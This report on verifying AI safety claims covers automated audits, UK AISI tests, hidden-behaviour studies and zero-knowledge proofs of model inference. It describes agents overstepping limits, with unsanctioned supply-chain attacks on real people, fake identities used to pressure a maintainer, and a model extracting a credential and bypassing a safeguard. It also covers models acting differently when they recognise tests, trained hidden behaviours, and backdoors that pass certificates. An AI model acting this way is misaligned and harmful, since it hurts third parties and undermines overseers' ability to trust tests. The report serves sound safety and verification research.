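Simulating a deployment needs only query access, provided the verifier can set the target model's instructions and tools. In the running example, the auditor could play a hospital technician whose questions gradually turn towards breaking into the network. A fixed list of requests would not capture this gradual shift.

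But the auditor is searching for failures, so the result is not a failure rate in the sense of the 2% claim. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and the auditor makes 20 independent attempts per audit, it will find at least one failure in about a third of its audits. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched rollbacks off to simplify its measurements. Even without rollbacks, the rate depends on which seeds the researchers chose.

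### Unrequested attacks in a simulated network

In July 2026, UK AISI found that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations that had no part in the exercise. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, which used several models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by corrupting software that the target relies on. The agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

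AISI then simulated similar situations to test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). A model wrote 100 scenarios, each a difficult cybersecurity exercise with a list of permitted targets and an internet connection that looked like an oversight. Most began with a list of failed attempts in a compaction message, the summary an agent writes of its earlier work when the full record grows too long. AISI used Petri to run each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks.

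In the results UK AISI announced on 28 September, 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs ended in a completed supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The difference between Astra and Sol is too large to be due to chance, even if the five runs of each scenario were so similar that they should be counted as one, leaving a sample of 100.

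AISI gave the model that wrote the scenarios guidance on which situations tend to provoke the behaviour, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in real use. If one real task in 10,000 put Astra in such a situation, the same rate would mean about three attacks per 100,000 tasks, before the filters blocked any. Nobody has measured how common such tasks are. AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

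Small changes to a scenario can also change the attack rate a lot. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to four in 49. In the same scenarios without that sentence, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A human operator might have said no, so the simulation could overstate the danger. It could also understate the danger, because many runs ended while Astra was still failing to open an email account or solve CAPTCHAs.

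Astra looked about twice as safe as Sol in OpenAI's own simulated deployment, although it had looked nearly five times as dangerous in AISI's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI put Astra through 54,218 tasks and recorded 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a script to bypass a safeguard.

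Both results can be right, because they are averages over different tasks. At OpenAI's rate of about 0.06%, a verifier would need about 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag. Testers can find out much faster whether a model is capable of some misconduct by using scenarios like AISI's, but these can't show how common it is. After the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

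### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes any of these rates harder to apply to real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results show only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish two kinds of awareness that distort results in opposite directions. A test can overstate the danger if the model concludes that its surroundings are simulated and attacks because no real person can get hurt. If the model instead concludes that somebody is testing its alignment (whether it does what its developers and users intend), it may avoid attacking, and the test then understates the danger.

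Eight models were run through the supply-chain scenarios, and each model's chain of thought was read. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, the main reason it gave when it did not attack, and how often it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking | Called tool results fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
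| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |

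GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but shouldn't be trusted equally. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 usually stopped because it considered the attack out of scope or harmful, but it and the other recent Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's later models behave better or are better at spotting the test.

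Astra's high rate is just as hard to interpret, because its responses nearly always described the tool results as fake. The reasons they gave may also be excuses. Souly and colleagues found one response that dismissed a file's digital fingerprint as synthetic because it supposedly had 63 characters, when it had 64.

A model's answers to direct questions do not reliably show how it will act. Järviniemi and colleagues cut off the record of the July incident just before Mythos 5 attacked, and edited the model's summary of its work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked in every simulated continuation. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models also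 often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm.

These findings relied on the models' full chains of thought, which a verifier with ordinary query access may not get. Even a full chain of thought shows only the suspicions a model writes down.

### Making a test look like real use

To measure realism, Anthropic gives a judge model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and asks it to pick the real one. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks the test, so 50% means the judge does no better than guessing. Anthropic found this measure more reliable than counting the suspicions the target model voices or asking it afterwards how realistic the test seemed. Giving Petri's auditor real system prompts, tools and code made its coding tests more realistic.

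A rate of 50% would still show only that this judge could not tell the difference. The target may detect clues that the judge does not, especially if it is the more capable model. To make its simulation convincing, AISI gave the auditor programs for calculating file fingerprints correctly and told it to go back and repair any mistake the target detected. Astra still called its tool results fabricated in 89% of runs.

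Extra material can also change what the auditor looks for. *Audit tools of the trade* reports that the behaviour an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives. If the failure rate changes after a verifier makes a test more realistic, the cause may be that the auditor asked different questions, rather than that the model was less likely to recognise the test.

Another approach, used in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), is to have an auditor continue recorded sessions between users and agents. To check whether the continuation reveals that it is a test, a judge compares both the original session and its continuation with 30 other real sessions. Ten of these contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone does not mark a transcript as a test. If the judge takes the continuation for real use much less often than the original,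 the auditor has made the session less realistic.

A complete replay is possible for single requests like those in the 2% claim. The verifier can send the model requests from real users and judge the answers, and nothing in the wording will mark the requests as a test. But the developer usually holds those requests and could leave out any that would make the model look bad. Replaying an agent's work is harder because once the new model does something the old one didn't, the recording no longer contains the right response, and someone has to invent one.

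### Looking for hidden behaviour

A verifier may also want to know whether a model has a tendency that nobody has disclosed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly released model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then measured how often an automated investigator could identify the behaviour. For example, one copy favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another had only praise for Anthropic's researchers.

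The researchers trained each behaviour into some copies of the model with 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and into other copies with 40,000 invented documents that described it. Questioning the copies often produced confessions, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. They trained some on transcripts with the confessions rewritten. For others, they used a method called KTO to penalise the original confessions as well.

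The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts per target with each of 13 sets of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three other tools, which also used only queries, let it write the opening words of the target's answer, have the target write the user's next message, or have the target continue raw text. These tools made no difference when the investigator wrote the prompts itself. When a helper model generated many varied prompts for it, success rose to 51.6% with the first tool, 53.2% with the second and 58.0% with the third. Giving the investigator transcripts from Petri lowered success to 30.9%, partly because it relied on them instead of exploring for itself.

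None of the five white-box tools matched the best query tools. Two steered the target by altering its activations, and the other three translated activations into something readable. On copies trained on documents and rewritten confessions, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On copies trained with KTO, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. One steering tool, meant to make the target more honest, cut overall success to 22.3% because targets began admitting to faults they did not have. The hardest targets were those that had learned their behaviour from conversations and were then trained with KTO. Average success on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

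Despite these results, weights may still be useful to an auditor, because the investigator often failed to use what the tools gave it. For example, one tool pointed to the format of programming-contest problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. A more capable investigator might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not try retraining the targets. But narrow training of this kind is known to leave clear traces in a model's activations, which should have favoured the white-box tools. The best query tools also need control over the raw format of the input, which a public chat service may not allow.

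Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and its investigator finds such behaviours 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance only to 6.7%. Even with the best tool's 58% success rate, it would fall only to 4.5%. The investigator in AuditBench also had the advantage of knowing that there was something to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) likewise found that query-only audits did poorly at exposing secret loyalties, and only somewhat better when the auditor already knew whom the model favoured.

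### What a passed test can establish

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no finite test of behaviour can identify a model's underlying disposition if the model can respond to signs of being tested. He calls the question of when behaviour is enough to identify a disposition the Alignment Verifiability Problem. A disposition, θ, determines how the model acts in every situation. The probability that it takes action a is

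π_θ(a | h, z)

where h is the interaction so far and z is any clue, however faint, that is correlated with being in a test. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A test E can produce only a limited set of interactions, and the verifier sees only the record D of what happened.
2. For any well-behaved disposition θ, there can be another, θ′, that acts exactly like θ when the clue is present and differently when it is absent.
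3. If the clue is present throughout the test, both dispositions produce every possible record with the same probability, so P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D).
4. No method of scoring the record can then tell θ from θ′. Passing the test shows only that the model's disposition belongs to a set that includes both.

Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. The argument resembles the earlier one about a developer that gives its auditor special answers, except that here the model itself recognises the test, and the developer may be honest. It assumes that the model can behave in both ways and that the test contains a clue the model can use. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. Because he trained it to do this, the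 example doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

A regulator does not need to know a model's disposition to measure how often it misbehaves in a test. Santos-Grueiro accepts that well-designed tests can put bounds on behaviour under the conditions they cover. The 2% claim is about a rate, so a verifier can confirm it without knowing whether the model refuses out of principle or because it has recognised a test. But the regulator also cares about real use, where the clue that reveals a test may be missing, and a bound from the test does not automatically apply there.

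It would apply, in a weaker form, if the verifier knew how often the model recognises a test. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the test requests, spread evenly across the test, and never mistakes a real user for a tester. Even if it refuses every request it recognises, its measured failure rate m is (1 − r) times its failure rate in use. The rate in use can therefore be at most

m / (1 − r)

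If a model misbehaves on 2% of test requests and recognises half of the requests as tests, its rate of misbehaviour in real use is at most 4%. If it recognises 90% of them, the rate could be as high as 20%. To rule out a rate of 5%, the verifier has to show that the model recognises fewer than 60% of the requests. Counting how often the model says it suspects a test can't show this, because it may have suspicions it never writes down. If the verifier replayed users' requests through an ordinary account, the model would recognise almost none of them as tests, and nobody would need to measure the share. This is rarely safe for agents, because the verifier would have to let the model act on real systems to find out whether it attacks them.

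## Can a developer prove a test score without revealing the weights?

A verifier normally has to rerun a safety test or take the developer's word for the score. The developer can instead publish the score with a cryptographic proof that anyone can check without seeing the weights or querying the model. This works even for models that outsiders can't query, such as one that an employer uses internally to screen job applications.

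### From a test to a certificate

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe a system that produces such proofs for many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and needs no conversation between the two sides. Suppose the developer's test contains 1,000 harmful requests, so that its 2% claim allows 20 harmful answers. The protocol would run as follows:

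1. The developer computes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and publishes it as its commitment.
2. It converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of simple arithmetic steps that turns a request into an answer. From the circuit and the weights it derives a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
3. It runs the 1,000 requests and records the answers.
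4. For each answer, it makes a proof that weights with the published hash turn this request into this answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so each token needs its own proof, but the developer can make these in parallel once it has the full answer.
5. It runs a second circuit that checks all the proofs, confirms that they share one hash, and counts the harmful answers.
6. It publishes a certificate with the hash, the requests, the count, the final proof and the key for checking it.

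The certificate proves a precise statement. Let h be the published hash, f(x, W) the answer that the model gives to request x with weights W, and J a rule that gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The statement is that there are weights W for which

H(W) = h and [J(f(x₁, W)) + … + J(f(x₁₀₀₀, W))] / 1,000 ≤ 0.02

The proof shows that some weights matching this commitment give this score on these requests. A developer that used other weights for even one request, or miscounted, could not produce a valid proof without breaking the underlying cryptography. The proof does reveal the model's general design, such as whether it is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

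The proved score has no margin of error, because it covers every request on the list. A claim about a wider pool of requests still needs a random sample.

South and colleagues carried out the fourth step on nanoGPT, a tiny language model. They consider the fifth much harder for generated text, because the second circuit must also check that the tokens are in the right order and score the finished text. A simpler option is to publish all the answers with their proofs and let anyone count the results. Outsiders can then look for patterns that can't be seen in the total, such as harmful answers concentrated in one topic. But rivals could train copycat models on the answers, and in a safety test the harmful answers may contain dangerous instructions.

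### Tying later answers to the same weights

After publishing its certificate, the developer could still serve a different model to the public. To rule this out, it can attach to each answer a proof that weights with a particular hash produced that answer from the user's prompt. The user then checks that the hash matches the one in the certificate. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this version check as feasible with current methods. The report also gives developers a reason to want the check, which is that it would expose tampering by their own staff.

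A proof takes far longer to make than an answer. South and colleagues therefore suggest that the developer "predict, then prove", sending the answer at once and the proof later. To save computation, the developer can make a proof only when a user or auditor challenges an answer, but that proof guarantees only that the certified model produced the challenged answer. If the developer knows in advance which answers it will have to prove, it can use the certified model for those and another model for the rest.

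Random challenges to answers that users have already received are harder to evade. By the rule of three, if one in 10,000 answers could not have come from the committed model, about 30,000 challenges have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Ensuring that every answer came from the tested model requires a proof for each one. Even then, a proof that arrives an hour later doesn't help a user who has already acted on the answer.

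### Checking a long sum with a few numbers

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Many of the newer proof systems rely on the sumcheck protocol, a method from the early 1990s that lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

Take the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 7, which add up to 13. The formula g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy produces all four when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check takes two rounds:

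1. The prover claims that the sum is 13. It adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x open, and sends the result, 3 + 7x. The verifier sets x to 0 and to 1, gets 3 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 13.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The formula 3 + 7x gives 38, so the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 38. It sends g(5, y) = 11 + 16y, which gives 11 and 27, and these add up to 38.
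3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3. The formula 11 + 16y gives 59. The verifier works out g(5, 3) for itself, also gets 59, and accepts.

If the prover claims that the sum is 14, the true formula, 3 + 7x, will fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 3 + 8x, which gives 3 and 11. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two cross only at x = 0. When the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 43 and the true one 38, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. In the last step, the verifier's own calculation reveals the false claim, unless one of the verifier's random choices landed on a crossing point.

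A real system picks from so many numbers that this practically never happens. It does the arithmetic modulo a large prime to keep the numbers manageable. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds.

In the last step of checking a language model, the verifier needs a value that depends on the weights, which it does not have. The prover supplies this value and proves that it agrees with the commitment. At each layer, the proof turns a claim about the layer's output into a claim about its input, so it works backwards from the model's answer to the request. For steps that are not sums or products, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a published table. The values the prover reveals during the proof leak a little information about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system has to mask them.

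### What proofs cost for language models

South and colleagues needed about 46 minutes to prove a single token from a version of nanoGPT with only 250,000 weights. Checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. At that speed, proving 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take nearly nine years if the developer made the proofs one after another.

Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly released model with 400 billion parameters. Its mixture-of-experts design uses only part of the network, about 17 billion parameters, for each token.

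According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve's prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The developer spends 39 minutes preparing its commitment, which then works for about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

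FlashProve hides the weights, but it accepts at most 1,024 tokens, works only with mixture-of-experts models, and assumes deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. By default it checks only one token per request, which would be too little for the 2% claim because a judge needs the whole answer to tell whether it is harmful. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard.

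*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that covers the whole answer, including where the model stops and any random choice of words. On one graphics processor, Sable proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. Across the three models he tested, the proofs were 106 to 477 MiB, and one processor core checked them in 19 to 56 seconds.

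Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point takes 18,445 requests, so a developer that proved each answer separately would come close to that limit in a single audit. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. For example, it could show that a hosting company runs the open model it advertises.

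*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) keeps the work manageable in another way, by splitting the proof by layer. Each layer of the model gets its own small zero-knowledge proofs, and commitments tie the output of one layer to the input of the next. A 12-layer model needs only about 83 KB of proofs. But Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 (the number of values the layer handles per token), where one layer took 94 seconds to prove on an ordinary processor. For the smallest GPT-2 model, which has a width of 768, Wang projects about 14 minutes for all 12 layers, assuming a graphics processor would speed up the main calculation 15 to 30 times.

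With NanoZK, an auditor short of time can choose to check only the layers that most affect the model's output. On three models, the most influential half of the layers accounted for 62% to 86% of the measured sensitivity. But a developer that can guess which layers the auditor will skip can falsify the calculation there. Wang accepts that full soundness requires checking every layer.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, replace the full proof with a random test. The developer commits to every activation the model computed on the way to its answer. The verifier then picks a random output neuron j (one of the network's basic units) and checks that its activation aⱼ follows from the activations aᵢ of the neurons that feed into it:

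aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. The verifier moves to a random neuron on the right-hand side, repeats the check, and continues until it reaches the input, so that the complete path connects the answer to the request. Checking scattered neurons worked poorly because the differences between two models mostly showed up in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass.

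The random-path test takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. In experiments on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, it never missed a substitute whose behaviour was very different from the original's, and the formal guarantee covers only such substitutes. The test might not detect a previous release of the same model, or one that the developer had retrained slightly to refuse more often. Anchuri and colleagues also failed to forge the activations behind a false answer using several natural strategies, but they have not proved that every strategy fails. The test also exposes the activations and weights along each path, so it protects a closed model even less than Sable does.

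| System | Model measured | Proving time | Proof size and checking | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, by South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | 0.7 MB, 2.7 seconds | Speed |
| NanoZK, by Wang | One layer of width 128 | 94 seconds | 5.7 KB, about 2 seconds | Scale, and full coverage if the auditor skips layers |
| Random-path test, by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Milliseconds | Moderately larger than a zkSNARK; one neuron per layer to check on each path | Security against every cheat, and secrecy |
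| FlashProve, by Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB, 17 seconds on 24 threads | Long prompts and random choice of words |
| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB, 19 seconds on one core | Secrecy |

These measurements come from different machines and cover different amounts of text, so they are only roughly comparable, but they show that proving a single test is now practical for a developer. If each request and its answer together filled 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could prove the 1,000 answers in about 2.6 hours on one processor. Sable would need about 26 hours and $64 for 1,000 answers at four times that length.

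Proving every answer that users receive still takes a lot of processor time. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much as vLLM, a common program for running language models, needs to process the same text. Proving one answer in 100 would therefore add 72% to 94% to the processor time for that step.

A proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it. Anthropic's team proved the soundness of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and wrote a slow verifier in the same language. The fast verifier meant for everyday use has no such guarantee, though the two agreed on every test proof. The team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe exactly the same system.

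Some proof systems also depend on public parameters that someone generates from a secret number. Anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which covers models with up to 70 billion weights, reports all its timings using test versions of these parameters, generated on the spot. A real deployment would need parameters from a setup ceremony that outsiders can trust.

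### Integer copies of the model

In most of these systems, the developer first makes a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers, then proves the calculation on that copy. Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which different machines can round differently, but a proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result.

A model's integer version does not always choose the same words as the original. Solberg found that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original had the same most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the versions disagreed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, the chance that a 100-token answer matches throughout is below one in 1,000 if the disagreements are independent. Consistent with this, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*,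 citing FlashProve's documentation, that none of 192 answers from an ordinary floating-point system matched the integer model's first choice at every token.

To prove its answers exactly, a developer therefore has to serve the integer version instead of its usual model. If it keeps serving the usual model, it has to accept a looser check that allows some deviation from the model's first choice. A developer that serves the integer version also has to measure the 2% figure on that version. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but neither test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

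Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove the floating-point calculation itself. The developer commits to everything the model computed, and the system picks random pieces of the calculation to prove. It checks each piece using the recorded inputs to that piece, so small errors do not build up across the model, and it allows for the rounding error that one step can cause. Song, an independent researcher, reports no false rejections in about 3.8 million such checks on five models. The largest complete run described in detail, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds. It is still unclear whether the fast version used for that run is fully zero-knowledge.

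With FlashProve-Next's default settings, a developer can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of sampled pieces from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song chose the defaults to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, which usually changes most of the computation.

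That tolerance matters much more in a safety test, because the first word of an answer often decides whether the model goes on to comply. A developer could replace an opening "Sure" with "Sorry" and let the committed model write the rest, which would probably be a refusal. In a 200-token answer, the developer would have replaced only 0.5% of the tokens, but the judge's verdict would change. Song acknowledges that the system does not protect against such small changes. To support the 2% claim, the developer would need to prove every token.

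### What a proved score leaves open

The certificate for 1,000 requests does not show how the developer chose them. Suppose the developer first tried 20,000 requests and the model complied with 5%. The developer could then pick 1,000 of the 19,000 requests that got harmless answers and publish a valid certificate for a 0% compliance rate. South and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

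The developer may also have trained the model on the test. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, address both problems by fixing the order of events. The auditor first decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable. The developer then commits to the weights and the circuit, and the auditor chooses the test requests only after that, so the developer can't train the model on the exact requests. The zero-knowledge proof hides only the weights, however. The developer must still see the requests to run the test, so the auditor needs new ones for each new model.

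For texts of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately rather than a complete run, so a full proof would take longer.

If the developer also supplies the labels and the circuit only counts them, the certificate proves that the count is correct but not that the labels are. A developer whose model gave 50 harmful answers out of 1,000 could label 30 of them harmless and prove a rate of 2%. Publishing the answers would let outsiders apply their own labels, but it could spread dangerous material. The developer could instead commit to a judge model and prove its verdicts as well, which takes more computation because the proof must cover a second model.

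Liang and colleagues' system can avoid the judge by scoring the model's probabilities instead of its answers. The auditor writes a set of refusals, and the developer proves what probability the model assigns to them. This differs from the 2% claim because a model could assign a low probability to the auditor's wording but refuse in other words, or assign it a high probability and still sometimes comply.

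The settings can also make a proved score misleading. Under deterministic decoding, the model with a 10% chance of answering the nerve-agent request with "Sure" refuses every time, so a FlashProve certificate could show no failures even if the public service chose words at random. Sable's proofs can cover random choices. Its random seed depends partly on a number the client supplies, so the developer cannot simply pick a seed that gives a harmless answer.

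Safety filters and hidden instructions also affect the result. If the 2% was measured with a filter in place, the developer has to prove the filter's decisions as well as the model's outputs. The user also needs to know that the served model receives the same hidden instructions as the tested one. Song's design includes these instructions in the commitment, so a user can confirm without reading them that they have not changed.

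The proof also doesn't show that the committed weights are those of the honestly trained model the developer describes. Any numbers that fit the circuit and produce the score will pass. A model with a backdoor can earn a valid certificate if none of the test requests contains the trigger, and every later answer, including those the trigger sets off, will carry a valid proof with the same hash. More generally, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof of inference establishes that an answer is consistent with the committed weights, but not how much computation went into it. They call for additional protections that tie a correct answer to a verifiable amount of computation.

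## What does the verifier learn from a proof, and what if it can see inside the model?

The colour-blind verifier in the two-ball test learned only that the balls differed, because he could have written the whole conversation himself. Cryptographers also judge what a proof about a model reveals by asking whether someone who has never seen the weights could have produced messages that look the same.

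### Secrecy by simulation

The verifier's view is everything it sees during a proof: the claim, the prover's messages and its own random choices. A simulator is an efficient algorithm that receives the claim but not the secret, and tries to produce such a view. A proof system is zero-knowledge if every efficient verifier V*, even one that breaks the rules, has a simulator S whose output no efficient test can tell from the real view:

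View(P(w), V*(φ)) ≈ S(φ)

Here φ is a true claim, w is the secret and P(w) is the honest prover. Suppose a verifier could work out some fact about the weights from a real proof. The same method would have to work on the simulator's output, because otherwise it would distinguish real views from simulated ones, which the definition rules out. The verifier could therefore have learned the fact without the proof.

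A small example uses arithmetic modulo 77, in which only the remainder after division by 77 counts. The prover knows a secret number, 10, whose square is 23, because 100 = 77 + 23. It wants to show that 23 has a square root without revealing the root. Each round has three steps:

1. The prover picks a random number r that shares no factor with 77, say 6, and sends its square, 36.
2. The verifier tosses a coin.
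3. On heads, the prover sends r, and the verifier checks that 6² = 36. On tails, it sends r times the secret, which is 60, and the verifier checks that 60² equals 36 × 23. Both leave a remainder of 58.

If 23 had no square root, the prover could prepare a valid reply to heads or to tails but not to both, because dividing the tails reply by the heads reply would give a square root of 23. A false claim therefore has at most a 50% chance of passing each round, as in the two-ball test.

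The simulator does not know the secret, so it guesses the coin toss before writing the first message. If it guesses heads, it behaves like the honest prover. If it guesses tails, it picks the final reply first, say 5, and works backwards to a first message that will pass the check. That message is 58, because 58 × 23 and 5² both leave 25. When it guesses wrongly, it rewinds the verifier to the start of the round and tries again, which takes two attempts on average. The finished rounds follow exactly the same distribution as real ones, so real ones reveal nothing about the number 10. (Anyone can find a root modulo 77 by trial and error, so a real system would use a number with hundreds of digits.)

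A dishonest prover can't copy the simulator because it can't rewind a real verifier, but it could cheat in every round if it knew the coin tosses in advance.

### Comparing a proof with a trusted party

For models, cryptographers often compare an ideal world with the real one. In the ideal world, the developer gives its weights to a trusted party, which runs the model on the verifier's request and reveals only the answer. In the real world, the proof system replaces the trusted party. The simulator receives what the trusted party would tell the verifier and must turn it into a realistic view. If it succeeds, the real protocol leaks no more than the trusted party would, but if it needs some further fact, the proof may leak that fact.

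*TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025), for example, reduces the memory and time needed to produce a proof by setting half of a model's weights to zero. A zero weight adds nothing to the result, so the developer can leave its multiplication out of the circuit. The method also rescales the model so that the numbers inside it cover a narrower range, which shrinks the lookup tables in the proof. For one small image classifier, the two changes together cut memory from 120 GB to 40 GB and proving time from 564 seconds to 307. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

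A circuit with fewer multiplications has a smaller verification key, so the verifier can estimate from the key's size what share of the weights the developer removed (set to zero). The simulator in the secrecy proof commits to made-up weights, gets the answer from the trusted party, and forges a proof with a trapdoor, a secret that real provers do not have. The commitment hides the weights, so nobody can tell that they are made up, but the key would be the wrong size if they contained the wrong share of zeros. Maheri and colleagues therefore give the simulator the share in each layer, and accept that the verifier may learn it too. They also treat the model's architecture as public.

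They argue that the rescaling leaks nothing more because it doesn't change the model's function. This argument seems incomplete, because the size of the lookup tables depends on the range of values inside the model. Unless the developer fixes that size in advance, the simulator would also need to know it.

Maheri and colleagues think it highly unlikely that knowing the share of zeros would harm privacy. A developer that disagreed could add dummy steps to the circuit so that its size indicated the share only roughly. More dummy steps hide the share better but slow the proof, and padding the circuit to its original size would lose everything saved by removing the zero weights.

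### What the answers reveal

The simulator receives the model's answers from the trusted party, so nothing the verifier learns from those answers counts as a leak, even though it may learn a great deal. Suppose a model scores job applicants by multiplying each of ten numbers by its own weight, then adding up the results and a constant. Eleven well-chosen queries reveal all ten weights and the constant, even if each answer comes with a zero-knowledge proof. Language models are far too complicated for this method, but a rival can still train a copy on their answers.

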